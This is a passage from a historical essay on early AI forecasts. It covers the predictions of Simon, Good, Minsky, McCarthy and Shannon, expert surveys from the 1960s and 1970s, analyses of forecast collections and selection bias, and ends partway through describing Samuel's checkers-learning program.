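In an interview for the magazine *Omni*, *Herbert A. Simon* (Stewart, 1994), Simon said that three of his four predictions had come true within ten years, all but the one about chess. *General AI and the principle of optimism*, a post from early 2019 on the blog Acquisition Talk, says that only the chess prediction ever came true, in the 1990s. The two accounts can disagree about the other three predictions because only chess has its own rules for deciding who has won.

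The chess forecast failed. By the deadline, MIT's Mac Hack could beat Dreyfus but was far from grandmaster strength. Three years later, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) that the program would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. That did not happen either. In a 1974 essay reposted by Symmetrical Data Security (2023), an amateur says he or she played Mac Hack no more than five times before it became too easy to beat. The program always rushed its pieces forward, so a cautious opponent could wait for its position to collapse.

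Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, doubted the forecast from the start and recalled laughing at it. He had read about Newell and Simon's chess program and saw nothing in it that resembled master-level play. In his memoir, which appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he adds that the program had never played a tournament game.

IBM's Deep Blue first played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It won the opening game but lost the match 4–2, as *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* records. In May 1997 it won a second match 3½–2½, thirty-nine and a half years after the Pittsburgh address. Simon had told Stewart in 1994 that he was off "by a factor of four", which implied a win in 1997. This revised forecast was right, although by then he could see chess programs' ratings rising and was predicting only three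 years ahead.

Simon's excuse for the original date was that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, and it never came. Whether more work would have been enough depends on why Deep Blue won. The two halves of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) disagree about this. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster, credited brute calculation, at 200 million positions a second. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge, and they had an argument. After alpha-beta pruning and similar shortcuts, Deep Blue had on average four or five moves to consider at each turn. If that number is *b*, the positions to examine multiply by *b* with each further turn, so doubling the speed of the machine gains only

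log 2 ÷ log *b* turns,

or half a turn when *b* is 4 and slightly less when it is 5. IBM had doubled the speed between the two matches. Half a turn could hardly account for play that every watching grandmaster found different in kind, so Simon and Munakata looked to the program's better judgement of different types of position.

This explains the improvement between 1996 and 1997 well, but speed was still necessary. By the same formula, a machine a million times slower would look about nine fewer turns ahead. Programmers in 1967 could not have made up that difference by working harder, unless they had found a way to choose moves as selectively as people do. According to Simon and Munakata, people almost never consider more than 1,000 branches. Newell and Simon had hoped to write a program that was this selective, but Berliner came to believe there was no hope of one until programs could learn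 through neural networks. The predicted result was therefore achieved by a different method from the one that had made Simon and Newell confident.

The usual candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, which concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations imply all its laws. Two of them allow terms to change places and brackets to move:

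*x* + *y* = *y* + *x* and (*x* + *y*) + *z* = *x* + (*y* + *z*).

The third, in which *n*(*x*) stands for "not *x*", is

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

Several distinguished mathematicians failed to settle whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996) that his theorem-proving program, EQP, had proved that they are. He started the successful run on 2 October 1996 and had the proof eight days later, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in the online post *breakthrough in AI*.

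The theorem was new, and the program found a proof that people had missed for sixty years. But McCune, in a statement reprinted by Mathesis Universalis (1997), stressed that finding the proof had taken more than "pushing a button". He ran the program many times, studying the results and changing the search settings between runs. A person had also proposed the statement that the program proved, so it is debatable whether the program discovered the theorem. The theorem's importance is even more doubtful. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications and no known practical ones. Even on a generous reading, the prediction came true 29 years late, and on a strict reading it might not have come true until the AI proofs of 2026.

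Simon, however, maintained that a computer had proved a significant theorem by 1967. He did not name the theorem in the interview. The most likely candidate is SAM's lemma, a result in a specialised branch of algebra. A theorem-proving program produced it in the mid-1960s, but the program worked interactively with a mathematician.

Simon's case for the music prediction depends on a change of wording. The 1957 prediction required critics to accept the music as having "considerable aesthetic value". In 1994 he remembered predicting "music of aesthetic interest", and said that he had played recordings of two computer compositions from Illinois to several professional musicians, who found them aesthetically interesting. He had not told them what they were hearing, which was a sensible precaution against prejudice. But computer music had already passed this test when he made the prediction, since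 he mentioned in the 1957 address that "a competent judge" found the ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting.

Psychologists eventually adopted the computer as a model of the mind, but not by 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder favoured the new approach, and found that as late as 1969 it ran no simulations of thinking. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. Simon wrote to Gigerenzer and Goldstein that even in his own department most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "did not become believers". Gigerenzer and Goldstein date wide acceptance to the arrival of personal computers in the late 1970s, and Simon found their explanation of the delay convincing. He conceded to Stewart only that one might "quibble about the word *most*".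 The second half of the prediction is loose enough to cover any theory that describes memory as storage and retrieval, so it could be counted as met by the 1980s, but Simon's own recollections suggest that it was not met by 1967.

In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon gave the reference in his reply, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position. Each prediction included the words "within ten years", and none clearly came true in that time, although Simon's claim is reasonable if futurology means naming things that will eventually happen.

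In later years Simon gave Berliner another defence, that science needs such predictions because they galvanise a field towards important goals. On this view a forecast is partly meant to recruit researchers, and its date need not be a best estimate. This defence fits badly with his excuse about chess, because if the work he expected was never done, the prediction had not galvanised enough people to do it.

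### Machines as capable as people

Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do" was much broader than the predictions of 1957, which concerned particular achievements. Muehlhauser notes that it came from a discussion of how people and machines would divide the work. Simon expected them to divide it by comparative advantage, an idea from the economics of trade. If a machine can process 100 forms or make two repairs in an hour, and a person can process ten forms or make one repair, the machine is better at both tasks. But the machine could process 50 forms in the time it takes to make one repair, while the person could process only ten, so it is more efficient to leave repairs to people. Simon therefore thought that in 1980 people would still drive earth-moving equipment, solve some of the less routine problems and provide services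 face to face.

Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon was forecasting human-level machines, which seems too lenient. Comparative advantage determines who does a job when both people and machines can do it, so it does not weaken the claim about what machines could do. Simon himself separated the two claims, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". His technological forecast failed, but his economic forecast was fairly accurate. People were still doing all the jobs on his list in 1980, mostly because machines could not do them.

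The most detailed early forecasts came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that people built one within a century, which he thought odds on. The range works out as

20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 years to 20 × 1.5 = 30 years,

or from about 1972 to 1989. He supposed that a sufficiently good machine might cost $100 million. People could then set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

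In 1962, Good described how people might build an intelligent machine. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much but would probably be achievable, and one equivalent to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, at a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), which is about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

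The argument assumes that the time evolution took to produce an ability measures how hard engineers will find it to reproduce. Good's observation that computers of his time could play draughts, which a lizard cannot, while nobody knew how to give a machine a lizard's ability to find its way about, lends this some support. But if reproducing a lizard's abilities is most of the problem, a forecast needs an estimate of how long that will take, and evolution gives none. Evolution also had no designers who could learn from its results.

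In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person, and thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. That central date was 15 years later than the one he had given 11 years before, so he now expected the goal to be 24 years away rather than 20. He deserves credit for giving ranges, costs and conditions when others gave a single date. But his ranges were far too narrow, since even the last of them ended in 2004 and nobody had built such a machine by then.

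Minsky's dates were less exact. In 1961, at 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The word "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute, but machines had not surpassed us when he died in 2016. In 1967 he made a bolder forecast, saying he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. Programs of that period could not hold an ordinary conversation, although they could beat a chess champion.

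### The *Life* magazine quotation

Minsky denied making the forecast that people most often attribute to him. In *Life* on 20 November 1970, Darrach described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level in a few months. Darrach added that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful and proposed 15 years instead.

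Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview in a 1997 book he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser collects the reasons for believing him. Darrach opens by describing how the robot, Shakey, rolled down a corridor, searched several rooms and pushed a block off a platform. But Bert Raphael, one of the researchers in charge, said that the group had been changing computers throughout the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him", and that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, but according to a later historian it "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

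The article also contains evidence against the quotation. It reports that Minsky and Papert had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert is supposed to have said that the machine needed a page of instructions to learn that Mary, who had a little lamb, "didn't have it for lunch". Researchers working at that level would have had little reason to expect a machine to read Shakespeare by 1973.

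Minsky might have said something of the kind without meaning it. John Horgan, a science journalist who interviewed him in 1993, recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (Horgan, 2026) that a former associate warned him about Minsky's "outrageous utterances". The associate advised Horgan to ask whether Minsky meant a remark, and "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". If Minsky was joking, the remark should not be counted as a forecast, and his signed statement of 1967 had allowed a whole generation. Websites still repeat the magazine's version as his own words, including *This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net*, which also misnames the robot as "Shakey the Dog".

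Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 is less convincing than his denial. He said in the 1997 book that he had shared McCarthy's realism, the view that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, and it is hard to reconcile with his 1967 conviction that a generation would be enough.

### Forecasts with very wide ranges

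McCarthy's estimate of five to 500 years dates from 1977, and a reporter wrote in 1978 that he gave the same range for domestic robots. He may have been more hopeful earlier. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade, and Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were close to those of Simon and Minsky.

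The top of Good's 1959 range was only 2.25 times the bottom, and his forecast was wrong. The top of McCarthy's range was 100 times the bottom, so he could hardly be wrong, but a sponsor could not have used his estimate to decide how long to fund a laboratory.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, proposed that people and computers work closely together, with people setting the goals and judging the results while machines did the routine work. Licklider was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance by themselves. Licklider wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

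Licklider's range is as wide as McCarthy's, but he could recommend a programme of research without settling the date. If machines took over after ten years, people would still have had ten useful years of working with them, and a longer wait would only make the research more worthwhile. Two years later he became the first head of ARPA's computing office, where he could fund the programme. The Air Force group's estimate was too early, since in 1980 machines did little military thinking without people.

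| Author | Year | Claim | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Robbins conjecture in 1996, if it counts as important |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Critics see considerable value in a computer's music | 1967 | Simon counted it as met, by a weaker test |
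| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories are programs or describe them | 1967 | Not met by 1967; wide acceptance of the computer model from the late 1970s |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972–1989 | Not met |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not met |
| Air Force group, in Licklider | 1960 | Machines alone do much military thinking | 1980 | Not met |
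| Minsky | 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Had not happened when he died in 2016 |
| Good | 1962 | A machine baby, then an explosion in science | 1978 | Not met |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Not met |
| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence substantially solved | One generation | Not met by 1997 |
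| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Not met |
| Minsky, according to Darrach | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973–1978 | Did not happen; Minsky denied the quotation |
| McCarthy | 1977 | Intelligent machines, after conceptual breakthroughs | 1982–2477 | Too wide to test |

### Shannon and Pierce in 1961

Other respected scientists heard the optimists' case and were not persuaded. One was John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories and later chaired the official review of machine translation. He spoke in the spring of 1961 at a lecture series that MIT's School of Industrial Management held for the institute's centenary. Greenberger (1962) edited the lectures as *Management and the computer of the future*. Pierce began by admitting that he was no expert on computers, then described what the programs of the day could not do.

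Shannon, commenting on the lecture, recalled a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged scientists by their opinion of computers. Those who saw computers as glorified slide rules were on the far right, and those who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking were on the far left. Moore had placed Shannon "a little left of center". Shannon put Pierce almost exactly in the middle and called his position very sound.

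Shannon also explained why a well-known theoretical argument for optimism did not help forecast dates. Turing had shown that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can imitate it. Shannon accepted this but noted that imitation usually makes things much slower, and that the programmer has to describe the thing being imitated exactly and in full, which nobody could do for the brain. The brain also seemed to work differently from the computers he knew. Its local wiring looked random, it survived the failure of many parts, and a large share of its cells were active at once. Those computers took one small step at a time, and a single wrong connection could upset them.

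McCarthy replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static and relied partly on practices that were already obsolete. The objection had some merit, since a list of present failures shows as little about the rate of progress as Simon and Newell's list of successes did. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and addressed McCarthy's points one by one.

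Minsky then argued from recent progress, saying that the IBM 704, a large computer of the 1950s, was solving problems about ten times harder than it had two years before. He thought it possible, though doubtful, that with a larger memory the same machine could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Minsky was also willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human, and eventually handwriting too.

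Pierce asked, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" He thought people enjoyed talking about future events because nobody could prove that they would not happen, which is essentially Bellman's complaint. Minsky had chosen definite tasks but had given no date, so his bets could not be lost. Pierce himself did not know what would happen.

In a 1963 article, Shannon predicted that heuristic programming would make remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years. He did not expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells in that period without a real breakthrough in neurophysiology, although Frank Rosenblatt was then making large claims for such networks. He thought the problem of machines becoming cleverer than people and taking over was "a long way in the future" and was not sure that it would ever arise. These forecasts held up well over the next twenty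 years. They were also vaguer than Simon and Newell's, which makes them easier to defend. But Shannon had considered what the existing methods lacked as well as what they had achieved, and he expected the missing parts to take time.

Muehlhauser thinks he might have shared the enthusiasm after fewer than 15 hours of talking mostly to people like Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours of serious study his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. He also found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no prediction about the pace of progress towards human-level machines. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts are a poor guide to what a typical researcher believed.

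## Surveys of experts and statistical studies of forecasts

Surveys can include people who never published a forecast. Researchers carried out three surveys on intelligent machines between 1963 and 1973, and much later others statistically analysed collections of old forecasts. Together, these studies suggest that Simon, Minsky and Good were more optimistic than most of their colleagues, at least by the early 1970s. There is much less evidence about what a typical researcher believed in 1960.

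### The Delphi method and RAND's 1964 study

RAND, where Newell and Simon ran their first programs, also developed the *Delphi study*, the best-known method of asking experts about the future. The experts never meet, since people in a committee may defer to a famous colleague, follow the majority, or defend an opinion because they have already stated it in public. Instead, they answer a questionnaire separately, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, and each expert can then revise their answers in the next round.

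*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a large trial of the method, in which six panels looked up to fifty years ahead. Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and just over half of these were RAND staff or consultants. Engineers and physical scientists were the largest groups, and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part. None of the Dartmouth organisers is on the printed list of outside participants, but the list omits anyone who did not give permission.

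The survey had four rounds, about two months apart. In the first, the experts suggested possible developments. In the second, they estimated how likely each development was to happen in each of several periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to calculate the year by which each expert thought the chance had reached 50%. For example, if an expert gave a development a 10% chance of arriving by 1974, 30% in the next ten years and 30% in the ten years after that, the total would be 40% at the end of 1984 and would reach 50% a third of the way through the following decade, in about 1988.

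Gordon and Helmer then reported the median and quartiles of these years. In the third round they asked panel members who disagreed with the majority to explain why, and in the fourth they circulated some of those reasons.

The automation panel considered several kinds of intelligent machine. The table gives its final answers for four items.

| Development | Median | Quartiles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
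| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Too vague to score |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not met by 2000 |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Not met by 2010 |
| International agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone a minimum income or its equivalent | 2024 | 2018–2100 | Not met by 2024 |

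The panel also expected automatic translation with correct grammar to arrive in the second half of the 1970s. Free automatic translation became available on the web in 1997, but it still made frequent grammatical mistakes.

The IQ item is the closest to human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most or all intellectual work as well as an adult. It is a much easier target, since a machine could pass a written test without being able to run an office. Even so, the panel was more cautious than Simon, dating the IQ item ten years later than he had dated machines capable of any human work. The panel's median date was still too early. In 2023, 33 years after that date, the psychologist Eka Roivainen reported in *Scientific American* that the chatbot ChatGPT had scored 155 on most of the verbal part of a standard adult test.

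Gordon and Helmer also asked three of the panels, including the one on automation, when they would be 90% confident that a development had happened. The 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. For the IQ machine, which the panel placed 26 years ahead, this would give

26 × 1.8 ≈ 47 years, or 2011.

If the panel followed the usual pattern on this item, even the date by which it felt nearly certain was too early.

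Agreement among the experts was not a sign of accuracy either. Across all the panels, the quartiles for a development expected in *x* years were on average about ⅔*x* and 5⁄3*x* years away. This pattern would put the quartiles for the IQ machine at 1981 and 2007. The actual quartiles were 1984 and 2000, so the experts agreed more closely than usual on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Some of this agreement came from changes to the question. The first version asked when computers would become the most significant source of intelligence on earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the IQ test, and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. They then explained that "comprehend" only meant the ability to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile to 2000. A minority had argued for an earlier date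 because they thought researchers would soon solve general pattern recognition, and this argument may also have persuaded some people.

The panel also changed between rounds, returning 10 questionnaires in each of the first two, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Only 15% of participants answered all four, and 42% answered just one. When answers converged, it was therefore hard to tell whether people had changed their minds. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this, and also that many questions were ambiguous and some respondents knew little about the subject. One participant complained that experts' opinions were being diluted by "a multitude of incompetent guessers".

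Another participant made Popper's objection, writing that the future "depends on discoveries as yet unmade and inventions as yet uninvented". Gordon and Helmer largely accepted this, saying that a study like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. Their more modest defence was that governments were already planning decades ahead on somebody's intuition, so they might as well collect that intuition systematically. This is a reasonable argument for asking experts, but it gives no reason to trust a particular date.

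In a later RAND article about the study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) wrote that many of the predictions had come true, and mentioned automatic translators and the loss of some jobs to robots. These developments did happen, but not when the panel predicted. It forecast automatic translation for the 1970s, and the good translators available in 2020 hardly make that forecast a success. Bauman did check the timing of the population forecast, which was too late rather than too early. The panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

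### Michie's poll of 1972

Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, asked people much closer to the field. In 1972 he polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. He asked when there would be computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the answers in three groups:

| Time from 1972 | Latest year | Share of answers |
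|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | No limit | 42% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Only about a quarter of the respondents expected human-level machines within the time that Simon predicted in 1960 or Good originally predicted in 1959. The poll casts further doubt on Darrach's claim in *Life* that many AI researchers expected such machines within 15 years.

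Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, put the median answer at fifty years, further away than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty. This comparison makes the group look slightly more cautious than it may have been. Michie seems to have offered only five possible answers, so Grace points out that someone who thought 35 years might have chosen 50. If the people in the middle group had spread their answers evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be

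20 + 30 × (50 − 27) ÷ 32 ≈ 42 years,

or about 2014. That is still within the range of later surveys or beyond it.

The 27% who expected human-level machines by 1992 were wrong. The middle group was probably wrong too, since few researchers would say that a computer had reached the adult level in all areas by the end of 2022. The largest group was probably right, but its members had said only that success would take more than fifty years, and Michie's figures do not show how much longer they expected it to take.

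The poll also leaves out details a planner would want. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident respondents were, so someone who thought 1992 barely more likely than not counts the same as someone who was certain. "Adult human level" could mean holding a conversation or doing every job. The number of answers is also slightly uncertain, since Grace counts 63 respondents, perhaps because a few of the 67 skipped this question.

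How much the poll counts against the field's reputation for optimism depends on the period. Grace argues that if Michie's respondents disagreed with the other forecasters of the time, the other forecasters were the outliers, because the main collection of old forecasts has only eleven others from before 1980. This is a good argument about the early 1970s, but it is weaker for earlier years because respondents in 1972 had seen the chess forecast fail and machine translation lose its funding. The same people might have given much earlier dates in 1960, and nobody is known to have polled them then.

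Muehlhauser thinks that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that most researchers had recognised the difficulty by the early to mid-1970s, if not before. Opinion changed at different times in different places. According to one history he quotes, MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when the computer designer Danny Hillis saw it as a new student in 1974, and he noticed that the problems were looking harder only when he joined it as a graduate student a few years later.

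### Asking about products

The third survey, *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), covered particular inventions. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, from Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto and the nearby Stanford Research Institute, divided AI into areas, imagined products that progress in each might lead to, and ran a Delphi study among AI experts. They asked the experts when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be sold commercially, and whether its uses were possible and desirable.

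This was a better question for a sponsor or a company than Michie's, because people can usually agree on whether a machine is on sale but may argue indefinitely about whether it has human-level intelligence. Separating the two dates also removes an ambiguity in many of the early forecasts. Researchers had working translation programs in the 1950s, but good translation for the public took another half century, so a forecast of "machine translation" could be early or late depending on which event the forecaster meant.

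Firschein and colleagues did not share the earlier enthusiasm and wrote that machines were "still remote" from a level of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought. They thought it important to study the effects of AI anyway, because computer applications were becoming more sophisticated and influential.

Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on human-level machines until 2005. Individual forecasts also became scarce. The collection he examined includes only three published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on trends in computing power. Companies invested heavily in expert systems for part of this period, and he concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks.

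### Armstrong and Sotala's analysis

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in past forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) draws on a collection of 257 predictions about AI. They could reduce 95 of these to a single date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates were roughly 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Good's forecasts of 1959 and 1970 both fit this pattern.

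Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts disagreed widely with one another and that, as a group, their forecasts looked much like those of non-experts. Recent forecasts resembled older ones that had already failed. If expertise helped people predict when human-level AI would arrive, one would expect experts to agree with one another more than non-experts do, or at least to give different answers. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that neither experts nor non-experts had shown much ability to forecast it.

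The newer forecasts resemble ones that failed, which is a reason to distrust them but doesn't prove them wrong. Someone who predicts every year that a result is twenty years away will eventually be right. A group of forecasters can also know which problems are hard and still disagree about how long those problems will take to solve.

Armstrong and Sotala compared forecast dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no tendency to predict intelligent machines for shortly before the forecaster's own death. Such a tendency, which the writer Kevin Kelly called the Maes–Garreau law, was a popular explanation for the dates, on the grounds that people want to live to see the machines. Under the law, a forecaster of 30 who expects to live to 80 should choose a date nearly 50 years away, and one of 60 should choose a date nearly 20 years away. Minsky's remark that machines might surpass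 people "within our lifetime" fits the law, but the forecasts as a whole do not. They fit better with a preference for dates about twenty years away, whatever the forecaster's age. Such dates are soon enough to interest an audience and far enough away that nobody can check the forecast for a long time.

### How the collection was made

All these findings depend on which forecasts got into the collection. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts from a later version of it and found that most came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were by a close group of futurists who began discussing such matters on mailing lists in the 1990s, or who were in regular contact with people on those lists. A further 23 came from interviews that one person, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together that makes

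5 + 18 + 23 = 46 of 65, or 71%.

The people who gathered the forecasts belonged to similar circles. Contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the risks of advanced AI, assembled the original collection. The institute had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders was among the futurists. Muehlhauser suggests that people from the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from the patterns in this collection.

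His objection especially weakens the comparison between experts and non-experts. Members of the same mailing list read one another's arguments, so 18 similar dates from them are not independent evidence. If editors and collectors prefer forecasts of about twenty years, the collected forecasts of experts and non-experts will look alike even if their unpublished opinions are very different.

The collection's weighting is another problem. Grace found that it counted Michie's poll as a single entry, then apparently counted it again by mistake because Firschein and colleagues had mentioned it in their paper. Even counted twice, the poll of more than sixty computer scientists carried about as much weight as two remarks by individuals.

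### Selection bias

*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the chance of getting into a sample depends on the thing being measured. An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, with opinions close to those in Michie's poll. Of those who expect human-level machines within 20 years, 40% publish their forecast, because it makes an exciting article. Only 20% of the middle group and 5% of the most cautious group publish theirs. Years later, journalists looking for early predictions quote half of the published forecasts from the boldest group, one from the middle group and none from the most cautious.

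| | Within 20 years | 20 to 50 years | Over 50 years | Share within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 25 | 35 | 40 | 25% |
| Published a forecast | 10 | 7 | 2 | 53% |
| Quoted later | 5 | 1 | 0 | 83% |

In the example, a quarter of the field accounts for more than four-fifths of the quotations, even though nobody lied or changed an opinion. Collecting every published forecast would remove only the second distortion. Historians could correct the first by dividing the number of published forecasts from each group by that group's publication rate, so that the 10 bold forecasts would represent 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 researchers, but nobody knows these rates for the 1960s.

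Quoting a striking sentence without its context can also make a single forecast look bolder. Muehlhauser found that writers often exaggerate the early hype this way, as with Simon's 1960 statement and the *Life* quotation, but he does not think the optimism is a myth. The founders who published bold forecasts had more influence on sponsors than the average researcher did, so the boldest forecasts may matter more than typical opinion in judging how the field raised money.

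Surveys reduce selection bias but do not remove it, because people can decline to answer, and nearly half of those Gordon and Helmer approached did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a far larger survey than Michie's, carried out in late 2023 by researchers from AI Impacts and several universities. They obtained answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That was 24 years away, about half the wait that the median respondent chose in 1972, although the target seems harder than Michie's. Unlike Michie, the organisers asked for probabilities. They also asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date for that question was 2116. The two questions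 sound similar, but their answers were 69 years apart, a wider gap than the one between the 1972 median and the 2047 forecast.

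## Learning programs and how far learning could be scheduled

Programmers could measure how quickly a learning program improved, whereas surveys and forecasts recorded opinions. If the program improved steadily, they might be able to calculate when it would reach a given standard. Learning might also save labour, which was one reason Turing had preferred to teach a child machine.

In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Arthur Samuel of IBM made a similar case from experience. Programmers had to spell out every method in exact detail, which was slow and expensive, and Samuel argued that a computer that could learn should eventually make much of that work unnecessary. A large, randomly connected network of artificial nerve cells, trained by reward and punishment, might learn almost anything, but the networks people could build were tiny compared with an animal's.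 Samuel therefore wrote a program that could learn only one task, playing checkers. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, tried the network approach.

### Samuel's checkers program

Checkers, or draughts, has simple rules and a clear winner, but it is far too large to search completely. Samuel estimated that a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. His program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and chose its move on the assumption that the opponent would always reply as strongly as possible. Apart from a fixed term for the advantage in pieces, the score was a weighted sum of 16 features:

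score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆.

Each *x* measured something about the board, such as which side controlled the centre, and each weight *w* set how much that feature counted and for which side. Samuel fixed the term for pieces himself because it defined the task, and the program would have learned to lose if the term's sign had been reversed.

The program learned the other weights by playing against itself under two names, Alpha and Beta:

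1. Alpha scored the current position and stored the result.
2. At its next turn, Alpha looked ahead from the new position, which gave a more reliable score, and compared the two.
3. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low. Alpha then gave more weight to the features that had raised the old score and less to those that had lowered it. If the new score was lower, it did the opposite.
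4. When a feature had repeatedly proved the least useful, Alpha replaced it with one from a reserve list of 22.
5. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case it was stuck with a poor combination.

Samuel reported a first series of 28 games.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
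|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | Extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | Improving steadily but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "Tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | Approaching a better-than-average player |

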